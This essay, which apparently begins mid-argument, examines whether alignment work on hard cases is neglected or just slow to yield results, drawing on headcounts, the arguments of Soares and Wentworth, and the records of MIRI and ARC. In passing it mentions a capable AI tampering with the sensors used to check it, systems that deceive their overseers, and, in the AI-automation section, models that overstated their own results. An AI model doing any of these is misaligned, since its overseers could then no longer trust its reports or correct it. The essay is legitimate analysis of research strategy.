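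This count's total for the whole field is barely higher than Arb's figure for iterative alignment alone. Much of the difference comes from who counts as a safety researcher. Arb includes the teams at AI companies that train finished models to behave well, while this count includes 15 FTEs at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind. A commenter noticed that the author's revisions had consistently raised the figures for past years, and suggested that the true total could be 50–100% higher.

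The July 2026 forum post *i think alignment work is more promising than control work* gives a more recent estimate of the technical field: 750 people in established groups, or 1,500 including students, fellows and less established independent researchers. About 20–25% of them do work that broadly looks like alignment, and 5–6% work on control. The post doesn't divide the alignment researchers by difficulty level, so it can't narrow the range for hard-world work.

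Funding figures would be a useful check on headcounts, but Arb Research does not collate them. It does list funders for many agendas. The learning-theoretic agenda has three FTEs and four funders, including the British government's AI Security Institute. A complete lack of willing funders therefore can't easily explain its small size, although the list doesn't show how much they gave.

### Soares's test for neglect

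An agenda's label can also be misleading, because researchers may study a problem that matters in a hard world without attacking the part that makes it hard. Soares argued in 2022 that nearly everyone was doing this. He sees the central difficulty as keeping a system aligned through the sharp left turn he expects, and he went through a range of research plans to explain why he thought "the larger field is basically not working on this particular hard problem".

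Soares asked whether each plan, if it succeeded, would help people keep a system pointed at a chosen goal through that change. One plan was to train AI systems to be truthful and then ask them whether they were plotting anything. He compared this with an apparently simpler task, building an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is easy to define because it is carbon atoms in a particular lattice, but he thought nobody knew how to make a very capable system keep pursuing it. Truth is harder to define, so a plan for truthful AI needs a solution to the diamond problem and more.

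Another plan was to train a second system to report what the first one knows, so that developers could catch deception early and train it away. Soares objected that the first system might gain most of its new abilities outside training, much as people gained theirs from culture rather than genes, and that further training might then not fix the problem in time. He also argued that the first system might start to think in concepts the second couldn't interpret. If the second system kept up by going through a sharp left turn of its own, developers would need some way to keep it honest.

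Soares was more positive about interpretability and wanted people to put more effort into it, but he thought researchers were aiming well short of understanding an alien mind well enough to redirect it. By this standard, many of the 100 to 200 people now working on reverse engineering might not count as working on the central problem. John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions was the only plan he welcomed as a real attack on that problem, though he had doubts about whether it would succeed. He also imagined Wentworth admitting that he mostly worked on something else.

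Soares warned that he might have misrepresented the people he discussed, and that he was summarising his views without fully arguing for them. He thought solving this problem was necessary but not enough, and he endorsed work on other real problems. The main weakness of his case is that it depends on the sharp left turn. In the post, imaginary versions of two researchers, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, suggest that he is overconfident about it and that a little cleverness in training might be enough. Someone who agrees with these objections would see the same research as addressing alignment quite directly. Soares replied that the problem may be easy, but nobody will solve it unless people try.

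So his claim of neglect nearly follows from his view of the problem. It can persuade someone who already thinks a sharp left turn is likely that very few people are working on the hard case, but it gives others little reason to think a sharp left turn more likely.

### Why people might drift towards easier problems

In December 2024, Wentworth offered an explanation for this pattern in *The Field of AI Alignment*. He compared most alignment researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. He assumed that most of the field was doing this and referred readers elsewhere for arguments that it was.

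His main explanation is selection, which he illustrates with two new researchers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she has no way to make progress on it, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help people judge their claims. He produces modest but tangible results, so he keeps going and funders keep paying him, even though it is hard to measure whether his work makes human survival more likely.

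Hard problems can end up with far fewer researchers than easy ones, even if both attract the same number of newcomers, because people may leave hard problems sooner. Suppose that 50 people a year start on each. If half the people on hard problems leave each year, and only a tenth of those on easy ones, the numbers eventually settle at 100 and 500. This gap doesn't depend on how valuable either kind of work is.

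Wentworth concedes this last point, writing that under his selection model it is "totally possible" that the easy things are the right things to focus on. The model explains how a field could neglect its most important problems, but the same pressures would operate in a field that had its priorities right. To show that people are working on the wrong problems, he needs a separate argument that the easy work won't help.

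Alice's story also contains some evidence against sending more people into the agenda she leaves. She leaves because she has correctly judged that she can't make progress, not because of fashion or pay. If most newcomers are like her, an extra one would achieve very little. A small headcount is least useful as a sign of opportunity when people have left because progress is hard.

### Companies and newcomers

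Wentworth's second explanation concerns AI companies. He imagines a chief executive called Sam who wants to win the race to build powerful AI and also needs a safety strategy, perhaps out of real concern. Sam consults Eliezer, who thinks alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing, and Paul, whose views leave a little room for thinking that racing is sometimes good. Sam adopts Paul's theory, and the version that spreads through the company supports racing more than Paul himself does. This can happen without anyone lying, because the company has a reason to prefer one sincere expert over another.

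Companies also have a commercial reason to employ people to work on easier difficulty levels, because customers want models that behave well now. Arb Research lists "most of the industry" as the funder of iterative alignment. The headcount of over 500 in iterative alignment is therefore weak evidence of how difficult anyone believes alignment to be, or of where they think another researcher would do most good. We can't infer beliefs from a budget, as Suppes does, when much of the money serves another purpose.

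A commenter on *i think alignment work is more promising than control work* concluded from this that people outside the companies should expect much less impact from work that companies are doing anyway. The same commenter thought companies still neglected many parts of alignment research, so this does not count against alignment work in general. It does suggest that independent researchers could reasonably lean further towards hard-world agendas than the field as a whole.

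In Wentworth's third explanation, people avoid the hard problem before they have really tried it. Carol is also interested in eliciting latent knowledge, and realises that a capable AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. Developers would then see nothing wrong, and would have nothing to learn from or train against. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on the sensors, but within seconds finds she has no idea where to start and goes back to something easier.

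Carol will find a justification afterwards. She may say that the full problem is impossible without a simplifying assumption, that solving the easier version is useful progress, or that her work will help align near-term AI systems that can then solve the rest. Most often, Wentworth thinks, she doesn't question her work, because the people around her treat it as useful. He thinks it is pointless to argue with these justifications one by one, because she would only find another.

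This makes his account hard to test. A researcher who had carefully chosen the easier problem for its higher marginal return would give some of the same reasons as Carol, so an outsider can't tell the two apart from what they say. It might help to ask what evidence would make a researcher switch, or whether they have ever spent serious time on the harder version.

If flinching is common, it can have a larger effect than selection. In the earlier example, suppose only 5 of the 100 newcomers each year start on hard problems. The field then settles at 10 researchers on hard problems and 950 on easy ones. Unlike Alice, the 45 newcomers each year who would otherwise have started on hard problems never find out whether they could have made progress.

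### The wrong recruits

Wentworth blames much of this on recruitment. He thinks most newcomers in recent years came through university clubs associated with effective altruism, which mainly attract fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates. He doesn't think people at that level can get started on the hardest problems, which he says takes roughly the skill of a physics postdoc, though not the qualification. He has only an undergraduate degree himself. In his experience, physicists who understand the hard parts tend to see ways to approach them immediately, as did many of the people at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. He would like to recruit more such people and let them form a largely separate community, because he expects the existing field would reward the wrong things.

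On Wentworth's account, hard-world agendas are neglected in the sense that they lack a particular kind of person, and another typical newcomer would probably end up like Alice or Carol. Suppose the 50 people on the hard agenda in the earlier example are all making progress, but only one newcomer in 20 could do the same. If the two agendas are equally tractable, the next suitable person would do 37.5 times as much good on the hard agenda as on the easy one. An average newcomer would do only about 1.9 times as much, and if just one in 100 could make progress, the average newcomer would do more good on the easy agenda.

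Wentworth's evidence is his own experience, and seeing a way to start on a problem isn't the same as making progress on it. But the field doesn't seem to be short of applicants. One estimate from within the field is that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety fellowships in 2026, and many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. If Wentworth is right about the skills required, it matters which applicants they choose. Even an extremely selective programme could turn away the people he wants if it selects for quick, publishable results.

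### Whether easier work is progress on the hard problem

A commenter on Wentworth's essay agreed that most work on aligning current kinds of models picks problems because they are easy to study, but thought it was a mistake to write off the whole field. Progress on a hard problem, the commenter argued, often doesn't look like an attack on its core, and AI itself is an example. For years, specialists in language and vision insisted that neural networks were only matching surface patterns and made no progress towards real understanding. They had a point, since the networks often failed at basic reasoning. Yet making those networks larger led to very capable systems, while research that pursued intelligence more directly did no better.

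The commenter also estimated that at least 90% of the papers at a leading machine-learning conference were useless for building general AI, even though the field was advancing alarmingly fast. A few people may still do good work when most of the work is bad and incentives encourage it.

Wentworth accepted that most research in any field is poor, but he complained that in alignment the most popular and admired work was poor too. He also proposed testing for indirect progress by asking whether the work would still matter once people had solved the rest of the problem and much else about AI had changed in the process. He thought research on aligning current models clearly failed this test.

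The commenter replied that AI researchers had also admired the wrong things. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and almost nobody noticed the paper on how performance improves with scale when it came out. At the time it was unclear whether a model that could write a story about unicorns was a first step towards general intelligence or just an amusement. The importance of work on aligning current models could be just as unclear now.

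The comparison is a good answer to the claim that easy work can't lead to a solution, but a weaker reason to expect that it will. People who scaled up neural networks could measure whether each larger model predicted text better than the last. If alignment is hard in the way Soares fears, methods may improve steadily on every test people can run and then fail on the first system that matters. The commenter also chose the example because it turned out well, and it leaves out the many unpromising approaches that never worked out.

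The two moved closer on interpretability. Wentworth considered it different in culture from most work on current models and said it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times more time than it seemed to have. But Wentworth called the other areas the commenter listed as promising, including scalable oversight and attempts to create deceptive models for study, basically useless for aligning AI much smarter than people. He later made an exception for one mathematical theory of how networks learn.

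Their disagreement affects how to interpret the headcounts. Arb classes debate as a worst-case agenda, while Wentworth uses it as his example of something easy. If the commenter is right, hundreds of people are already doing work that may help in a hard world, and the agendas Wentworth favours are a small part of the total.

In 2025, one critic who shared Wentworth's worries about hard alignment thought that people with those worries were partly responsible for the neglect. In this commenter's experience, researchers on mainstream agendas would often reconsider when somebody went through their work in detail and explained how it could fail, but they mostly heard the same general objection repeated. Wentworth replied that he expected almost nobody to do useful work as a result of such criticism, because the people it was meant for would have to think in an entirely different way.

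If the critic is right, persuasion could move some existing researchers to harder problems, and Wentworth's separate community would make that less likely. Wentworth has a reason to doubt that persuasion would work, since someone who agrees that the core problem matters still needs to find a way to start making progress on it. Neither Wentworth nor the critic gives figures for how many researchers have changed direction after such conversations, or what they achieved afterwards.

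Another reply disputes that the mainstream is avoiding the problem. In an exchange about whether the AI safety community even tries to align systems smarter than people, one researcher argued that control, monitoring a model's written reasoning, and several similar methods could each make the difference between catastrophe and survival. The researcher added that these methods might solve misalignment even if nobody could know in advance that they had. Soares and Wentworth set a higher standard, closer to a solution that people understand beforehand. Whether that standard is necessary in a hard world again depends on how hard alignment is.

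By July 2026 the argument had also been applied to dividing safety work among agendas for handling misaligned models. *i think alignment work is more promising than control work* gives control a twofold advantage for having so few people, but otherwise rates it about a quarter as valuable as alignment at the margin. The post concludes that the field should have about eight people on alignment for each one on control, up from around four. Arb classes control as a worst-case agenda, so the post is an example of counting a small headcount in such an agenda's favour while still wanting its relative share to shrink. The post also gives Wentworth some support, saying that people disagree about why an AI would be misaligned and that much alignment work therefore misses the central issue.

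### Neglected topics in other sciences

Alignment research is too young for anyone to check whether its unpopular topics were valuable. Researchers have studied this question in older sciences, where they can compare what people chose to work on with other evidence of what was worth studying.

Most biomedical research concerns only about 2,000 of the roughly 20,000 human genes. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger and colleagues (2018) trained a statistical model to predict how many papers there were on each gene. A small set of chemical, physical and biological properties, and existing knowledge of related genes in laboratory animals, predicted much of the variation. Many of these properties had made a gene easy to study with the tools of the 1980s and 1990s. Biologists kept studying the same genes after better tools arrived,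 even though many of the ignored ones had known links to disease. Junior researchers who worked on little-studied genes were about half as likely to later lead a laboratory.

This resembles Wentworth's selection model, and shows that convenience can shape a field for decades after the original reason has gone. But biologists can study an ignored gene with much the same methods as a popular one, so the next researcher has a good chance of learning something. People who avoid hard alignment may be avoiding a problem that nobody has the tools for yet. Geneticists also had independent evidence that some ignored genes mattered, while the importance of hard-world agendas depends on how likely it is that alignment is hard, which is disputed.

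A field can also become less open to new ideas as it grows. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In years when a field published more papers, citations went disproportionately to papers that were already famous, and new work was less likely to displace them. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. Chu and Evans suggest that readers who face too many papers fall back on well-known work, and that new ideas face too much competition to gain attention gradually.

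Alignment is far smaller than that. One search of several machine-learning conferences found 2,328 accepted papers on AI safety between 2019 and 2026. The effect is more likely to reach alignment through machine learning, the much larger field where many alignment researchers publish and look for jobs. Citations also measure attention rather than truth, so the study can't show whether the overlooked papers deserved more attention. It still gives some reason to doubt that hard-world agendas will automatically get their share of attention as the field grows, and some support for Wentworth's idea of a separate community.

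Rzhetsky and colleagues (2015) come closest to asking how a field should divide its effort. *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* treats biomedical chemistry as a network in which each discovery links two molecules or other entities. Links between entities that were far apart in the existing network count as more difficult. From millions of papers and patents over 30 years, Rzhetsky and colleagues inferred how scientists chose their problems, then simulated thousands of other strategies on part of the network. Scientists mostly added links around molecules that were already important, and grew more cautious over time. This strategy suited scientists whose careers depended on steady output, but in a mature field it was much less efficient than taking more risks. Publishing failed experiments would also have sped up discovery.

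The point about failures applies to Alice. She spent months learning why a problem was hard, and if she published nothing, the next person would have to learn it again. A record of failed attempts would also help people judge whether an agenda has few researchers because nobody tried it or because many tried and gave up. The case for taking more risks is harder to apply to alignment. The simulations assume that there are links to find and that a scientist who tests one learns whether it is real. Someone with a theory of how future AI will generalise may be unable to check it for years. The cautious strategy also worked well early in the exploration of the network, and alignment research is arguably still at that stage.

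## The case that extra researchers on hard-world agendas produce little

Two organisations that work on hard-world agendas have left a partial record of their attempts and results. MIRI doubled its research team and later moved most of its effort out of alignment research. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small theory group, progressed slowly for years and then sped up. Slow progress could mean that one more researcher would have added little, or only that a handful of people can't do much in a few years.

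### Four reasons for low returns

Sometimes nobody knows how to start on a problem. A newcomer, like Wentworth's Alice, spends months on approaches that others have already tried. A bigger team with the same background mostly repeats those approaches, but people from other fields may each have a small, independent chance of finding a way to start. If each has a 1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% with ten people and 63% with a hundred. Such a problem needs many people who think differently, most of whom will achieve nothing.

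In other cases researchers have plenty of ideas but no feedback to show which ones work. They can write paper after paper without getting closer to a solution, because nobody knows which papers to build on. They need a test, such as a small example with a known answer, a benchmark, or a claim precise enough to prove or refute.

There may also be very few people who can contribute to hard-world agendas. If so, the average newcomer would add little and might even slow down the people teaching them, though a suitable newcomer would add a great deal. Better recruitment and training would help, as would restating parts of the problem in terms that outsiders already understand.

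Finally, some steps have to wait for others. If a fraction *s* of the work must happen in order and *n* people can share the rest, they finish

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

times as fast as one person would. When *s* is a half, a project that would take one person ten years takes ten people five and a half years, and a hundred people just over five. An earlier start would help, and so would workers who think faster, but a larger team soon stops helping.

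In all four cases, an agenda's results show only that it made too little progress. The organisations' own documents give some idea of which reasons applied.

### MIRI's research push

MIRI concentrated on agent foundations from 2013 and, according to MIRI (2024), moved to a more engineering-heavy programme in 2017. Soares hoped to find new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the gradual adjustment used to train today's neural networks.

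MIRI planned to hire about ten research staff in two years. According to MIRI (2019), eight had joined by December 2019 and a ninth was due in February, which would bring the team to 20. Soares reported that progress was steady but slower than expected. MIRI still thought more researchers would speed it up, and hoped to hire about ten more by the end of 2021.

A year later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope for it to keep it as their main focus. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue the work. A lack of money doesn't seem to have caused the failure, since MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million that year and had enough support to skip its winter fundraiser.

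One failure after one round of growth is only weak evidence of low marginal returns. Suppose someone is evenly split between two views of MIRI's approach. On the hopeful view, each doubling of total effort adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a solution, which is Kwa's baseline, and on the other view it adds 0.1 points. A single failed doubling lowers their credence in the hopeful view only from 50% to 47%. Lowering it to a third would take five failed doublings, or 32 times the original effort.

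Soares and Yudkowsky had seen the work from the inside, so their loss of hope should count for more than it does in this arithmetic. But Soares didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory. If the execution was poor, MIRI may have needed different people or better management. If the subject was too difficult, MIRI may never have had a workable approach. And if the theory was flawed, a team of up to 20 had worked on it for three years without discovering that, which suggests that they lacked feedback.

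The documents best support a lack of feedback as the explanation for the low output. In 2019 Soares's main sign of progress was that he felt a little less confused each week, and he admitted he had expected more exciting results by then. Feeling less confused can be a good guide in mathematics, where a proof eventually confirms it, but this research had no comparable check. MIRI also kept most of the work private by default, so few outsiders could point out mistakes or build on it.

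MIRI published several results in these years. It was especially pleased with "Risks from Learned Optimization", a 2019 paper by Hubinger and four co-authors that explains how training could produce a system with goals of its own. In 2020 MIRI highlighted a new mathematical description of agents and a theory of how to reason when every hypothesis one can consider may be false. However, none of these results provided a way to align a powerful system.

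### The turn to policy

MIRI (2024) concluded that alignment research across the field, including its own, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". MIRI had begun scaling back its research programme in late 2020, and by the end of 2024 it put policy and communications first.

That decision compared two uses of the same people, and the prospects for both had changed. MIRI had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, but it had also found the public and policymakers more receptive than expected. An organisation can sensibly leave a field where returns are steady if returns elsewhere have risen. MIRI's doubts also concerned time as well as the researchers' productivity, since it expected alignment research to need more time than it was likely to get unless policy could provide it.

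One staff member disagreed, and thought research was still MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term. Even this person wanted more of it to go towards technical work that would help regulators, such as safety standards, and didn't propose renewed work on the 2017 programme.

MIRI's history is fairly good evidence that more people would have added little to its programme as MIRI ran it. It is much weaker evidence about hard-world agendas in general, because it covers one approach and about 20 researchers. The small number of researchers who remain may not be fully separate evidence either. A commenter on MIRI's strategy update predicted that it would dissuade other people from technical research, and if it did, the number is small partly because of MIRI's own judgement.

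### ARC before it had a benchmark

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, founded ARC in 2021 to work on alignment theory. ARC's first large project was eliciting latent knowledge, the problem that Wentworth's Alice gives up on. In early 2022 ARC offered prizes for proposals. It received 197 and gave prizes to 32, but none solved the problem.

The contest gives only limited support to the case for low returns, even though it suddenly increased the number of people thinking about a hard-world problem. Most entrants had only a few weeks, and a prize for proposals rewards the first steps of an idea more than the years of work that might follow. ARC later described its earlier prizes as either more pedagogical or less central to its agenda. The results show that many clever outsiders could find approaches worth paying for and that a solution wasn't easy to find, but not what a full-time researcher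 would have added.

ARC then turned to what it calls heuristic arguments, which estimate a mathematical quantity by plausible reasoning when no proof is available. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, was very sceptical of this approach. He argued that nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments and rough intuitions, and he expected alignment to advance the same way. He was at least as doubtful about MIRI's abstract work on decision theory.

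Aschenbrenner did not think alignment was intractable, though. He estimated that the world had about 300 alignment researchers and perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning, so he regarded the lack of progress as almost no evidence about how hard the problem was. He thought that theory had poor returns and that the field as a whole had too few people. His view of theory made sense in 2023, when ARC had no benchmark and AI systems could not yet do research-level mathematics. Both have since changed, but his main point, that theory may have little to do with how real systems work, doesn't depend on either.

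ARC's results from this period partly support his view. *Research update*, an ARC paper on what a good heuristic estimate should look like, tested one definition on two fairly simple mathematical problems. The researchers met barriers in both, so they rejected the definition and left the question open. This was useful because nobody else needs to try the same definition, but the group was still working out what it was looking for.

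### What changed in 2025

ARC's researchers then adopted a more concrete goal. Eric Neyman, who first worked there as an intern in 2022, wrote in ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) that conceptual and theoretical progress that year was the fastest he had seen.

The goal concerns failures too rare to measure by sampling, which means running a model on many random inputs and counting how often it does something catastrophic. In Neyman's example, a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who understood the model well enough to identify the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total.

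ARC wants algorithms that work out such estimates from a network's internal structure and are at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. If an algorithm can match sampling on every network, Neyman expects it to do much better on trained ones, which have more structure to exploit.

By late 2025 the group had met this standard for some problems in geometry and probability. It also had a working algorithm, with a proof sketch, for simple networks with random weights. Trained networks are harder, and the group had made partial progress on one narrow kind, two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained.

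ARC's team stayed very small through all this, and ARC now lists five full-time researchers. Neyman credits the new goal. If he is right, a lack of feedback had been holding the group back, and a sixth researcher in 2023 would probably have achieved less than one would now. A low return in one year is therefore a poor guide to the return a few years later, especially when one good benchmark can change it.

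### Different obstacles within one agenda

ARC's work also shows why giving an agenda a single marginal return can be misleading. ARC researcher Mike Winer described the main parts of its plan in 2026 and was frank about the state of each.

| Part of the plan | State in 2026 | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates for new kinds of network | Several working algorithms, and each new one teaches the group something | Mostly a lack of hands |
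| Finding the structure that training creates | No non-trivial example that the group fully understands | No clear line of attack |
| Handling real-world data | Recently became a series of well-defined questions | Too much background for outsiders to pick up quickly |
| Deciding what a system should be aligned to | Very little recent thought | Few people know both ARC's methods and the wider field |
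| Detecting good results that happen for the wrong reasons | Nobody has stated the idea precisely | No clear line of attack |

Winer calls the work on new kinds of network "extremely parallelizable". ARC could ask one academic to extend its methods to transformers, the design behind current language models, and another to try a problem from physics. An extra researcher with the right mathematics could be useful on this work almost at once. But Winer can't say how a method for detecting good results that happen for the wrong reasons would work, and he suspects that none of his colleagues can either.

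The plan is also sequential, since ARC is betting that it can handle random networks first and then learn to update its estimates at each step of training. The methods for random networks still fail as networks get deeper. More people could work on that problem, but most of the work on trained networks would benefit from waiting for a solution.

Christiano has returned to lead the group, and in *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) he argues that the safety community undervalues such work. He gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and about a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time. Including some smaller benefits, he thinks ARC might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6% over the next few years.

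That is 0.4 percentage points, or 0.08 for each of the five researchers. If the roughly 750 people in established technical safety groups eliminated the entire 20% between them, they would average less than 0.03 points each. Christiano is therefore claiming that ARC's people do far more good than most. He is recruiting for ARC, and his figure will seem high to anyone who shares Aschenbrenner's doubts. The figure is also an average, so it can be high even if a sixth researcher would add very little.

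Christiano thinks the hard world is less likely than not, but he has chosen to work on it himself. He still thinks most alignment research should aim at a scientific understanding of current kinds of systems, with a little effort on fundamentally new methods. He reasons about where one more good project would help, and the resulting mismatch is the reverse of the one in the 75% example.

### An open contest

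In 2026 ARC opened part of its central problem to the public through the White-Box Estimation Challenge. Entrants had to estimate the average output of a random network within a fixed compute budget. They could use any method, including sampling, and ARC encouraged them to use AI models. Unlike the 2022 prizes, this contest had a numerical score.

Many people took part. *A technique census of Phase 1*, by one of the participants, mentions a write-up whose author had looked at 1,405 graded submissions. The results fell short of what ARC had hoped for. *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, a notice from AIcrowd, which ran the contest, reports that the best methods in the first phase tended to be variations of sampling. On networks 32 layers deep, ARC's own kind of method barely improved on its simplest version, though it had been 46 times better on networks four layers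 deep.

The organisers made the networks wider and shallower for the second phase, partly to make ARC's approach more competitive. This is less worrying because ARC had already reported that its methods worked best on wide networks and broke down on deep ones.

The census also shows that people working on a problem separately can duplicate each other's work. Five participants independently ran into the same limit on ARC-style methods, and two teams built the same set of 66,048 test directions without knowing about each other. This repetition makes the findings more trustworthy, but a coordinated group could have confirmed them with less work. The leading entrants had published nothing about their methods, because the main prizes depended on the score, which gave them a reason to keep quiet. An extra entrant could easily have taught ARC less than an extra colleague would have.

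Even so, ARC learned something from the contest about where its methods fail, for $50,000 in first-phase prizes. People outside a tiny field can evidently do useful work on a hard-world agenda once someone has turned part of it into a problem whose solutions can be scored.

### How scarce suitable people are

MIRI looked for recruits systematically. Its hires in 2019 typically came from free four-and-a-half-day workshops for computer scientists. MIRI held eight that year and ran a separate summer programme for mathematicians. It hired four or five research staff a year, roughly one for every two workshops, although some participants went to other safety organisations instead.

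The yield seems low, but MIRI was looking for an unusual kind of person. Much of its work used Haskell, a programming language popular with theorists, and MIRI described its research niches as "far more unusual and constrained" than those at Redwood Research, another safety group, to which it often sent good applicants. The workshops therefore measured how many people fitted MIRI, which may be far fewer than the number who could contribute to hard alignment in some other way.

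The low acceptance rates at AI safety fellowships also don't show how many of the rejected applicants could do theoretical work. Programmes could find out more by following the careers of people they almost accepted.

The number of people existing groups can absorb may matter as much as the number available. ARC paused hiring in January 2024 after a round aimed at theorists. In 2026 Christiano expected the group to grow rapidly, but he first advertised for a chief of staff and someone to lead the automation of its research, with another round for researchers to follow within months. ARC's leaders apparently thought at the time that management and AI tools would help at least as much as a sixth theorist.

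### What AI labour changes

Most of this history took place before AI could prove major theorems. In October 2026, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse*, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open question about how well algorithms can find approximate solutions. The proof came with a computer-checkable version. If a hard-world agenda can state what it needs as a precise conjecture, a researcher no longer has to spend years looking for a proof or find a colleague to do it.

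In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, Joe Carlsmith explains why automation should help some agendas more than others. He expects AI to do well at "empirical alignment research", which resembles ordinary science, because experiments show whether the work succeeded. He is similarly hopeful about work that formal methods can check. "Conceptual alignment research" is harder to automate because people evaluate it mainly by thinking about it, and they often disagree. Alignment is also a young field, with few good examples for an AI to learn from and few experts to judge its output.

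Theoretical agendas contain both formal and conceptual work. ARC's benchmark is mostly precise, but it requires an estimate to be "mechanistic", meaning derived from the network's structure and not from a sample of its behaviour, and ARC has no formal definition of this term. An AI system can try to prove that a given algorithm beats sampling, but a person still has to decide whether the algorithm is the kind ARC wants.

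Being able to check an answer isn't always enough, however. Epoch AI, a research group, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, October 2026). The models could run experiments and measure the results, and they spent thousands of dollars doing so. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Yet Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that OpenAI's proof used a completely new construction. So AI can produce new ideas, at least when the target is an exact statement and each step is easy to check, but hard-world agendas often lack an exact statement.

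The benefit to a whole agenda depends on how much of its time goes on the work AI speeds up. Suppose AI makes proofs and calculations ten times faster but doesn't speed up the choice of concepts. An agenda that spends 80% of its time on proofs and calculations would move about 3.6 times as fast. One that spends 20% would move only 1.2 times as fast, and choosing concepts would take up almost all of the remaining time.

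ARC is already trying to take advantage of this. Christiano says that its researchers use AI extensively and that language models can increasingly automate the technical work. He is less confident about conceptual research, and warns that what AI produces there may remain "slop" that looks good in the short term. In the discussion under the census, one contestant said that AI tools had done most of the work and wished they could have contributed more new ideas of their own.

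Somebody also has to check what AI produces, so expert judgement may become scarcer as AI makes proofs more plentiful. ARC has a collection of tiny trained networks, one with only 432 parameters, and Christiano says that explaining them would be a huge milestone. Under his announcement, a commenter posted an AI-written summary of a tool that supposedly explains several of them exactly. The commenter kept the code private but offered to show it to ARC. The claim matters a good deal if it is right, but a group of five can't investigate many such claims.

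Work on easier difficulty levels has probably gained even more. Anthropic had AI researchers develop methods to correct ten known alignment failures. The best of these did better than methods from 28 experienced people who had up to eight hours each. Giving the AI researchers human ideas to start from didn't improve their results.

AI helps more with easier agendas, which could count for or against moving people to the hard case. Researchers on those agendas now get more done, so they may solve more of the problem in worlds where alignment is fairly easy. But if AI already outperforms experienced people on well-understood failures, one more person working on them may add very little. Human researchers would then do more good where AI is still weak, if they can make progress there themselves. It is still uncertain whether they can, because AI mostly helps with proof and only a little with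 missing concepts or missing feedback.

### Telling neglect from low productivity

If hard-world agendas are merely neglected, adding more researchers, including good ones, should produce results, but if extra people achieve little, the newcomers should mostly repeat old failures. A few kinds of observation would help show which explanation is right, though the existing evidence is thin.

| Observation | Expected if the agenda is neglected | Expected if extra people achieve little | Evidence so far |
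|---|---|---|---|
| Output per person as an agenda grows | Holds up fairly well | Falls quickly | MIRI's growth to 20 researchers, without a measure of output |
| What well-qualified entrants achieve | New results within a few years | The same dead ends | ARC's contests and some individual cases |
| Why people leave | Pay, career prospects or lack of funding | They were stuck | MIRI's account of its own staff |
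| Results of random or sudden funding | Rise noticeably | Hardly change | No lottery, and few useful increases |

ARC's planned growth could become a better test than MIRI's, because ARC has a benchmark. Someone could record how much each additional person-year improves its estimates, and for which networks. If Winer is right about the obstacles, new people should speed up work on new kinds of network while the search for structure stays slow. Christiano thinks that if ARC's bet fails, there is a significant chance the group will know within 6 to 12 months. But AI tools are improving at the same time, so faster progress at ARC wouldn't prove that the extra people caused it. Records of how much AI each project used would help.

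Most evidence about strong new researchers comes from single cases. Hubinger led the work on "Risks from Learned Optimization" before he joined MIRI's staff, and a MIRI researcher rated it as highly as MIRI's best-known exposition of its own agenda. This shows that a capable newcomer can produce work that specialists admire. Newcomers who produced nothing are harder to count because people rarely write about them. A group working on an agenda could publish what every new researcher had done after two years, including the failures.

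Researchers' reasons for leaving hard-world agendas should be the easiest evidence to collect. In 2020, some of MIRI's staff left because its direction had shifted away from work they were particularly suited to. Its leaders had already lost hope by then, which suggests the research was producing little, but other staff stayed to try to rescue it. A survey of people who had left several of these agendas would be cheap. It should ask what they had tried and whether more time, money or colleagues would have kept them there, since "I wanted a different job" could mean either that the work was unproductive or that it lacked resources.

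A sudden increase in funding can show what extra research produces only if the money pays for research. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports gifts of $10 million and $2.9 million early in the year, together more than twice what it had expected to spend in 2024. But MIRI (2025) had planned to concentrate on communications and governance in 2026, so the gifts will reveal very little about what more funding for alignment theory would produce.

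Nobody seems to have assigned funding for hard-world agendas at random. A grant-maker could choose by lottery among applicants it considers equally good and, a few years later, have judges rate everyone's work without knowing who was funded. But the field is small. If funding raised the share of applicants who produce a real advance from 5% to 10%, the grant-maker would need more than 400 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. If funding raised the share from 5% to 40%, 20 to 25 in each group would be about enough. A lottery could therefore reveal severe neglect, but a modest effect would be almost impossible to distinguish from none.

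## What a single estimate of marginal return leaves out

Even if a grant-maker ran a huge lottery and learned exactly how much one more researcher adds to each agenda this year, the estimates could still be misleading. Some research is useful only after many years, or mainly to people working on other agendas. Nobody is in charge of sending researchers to the agendas with the highest estimates, either.

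### Early and late deadlines

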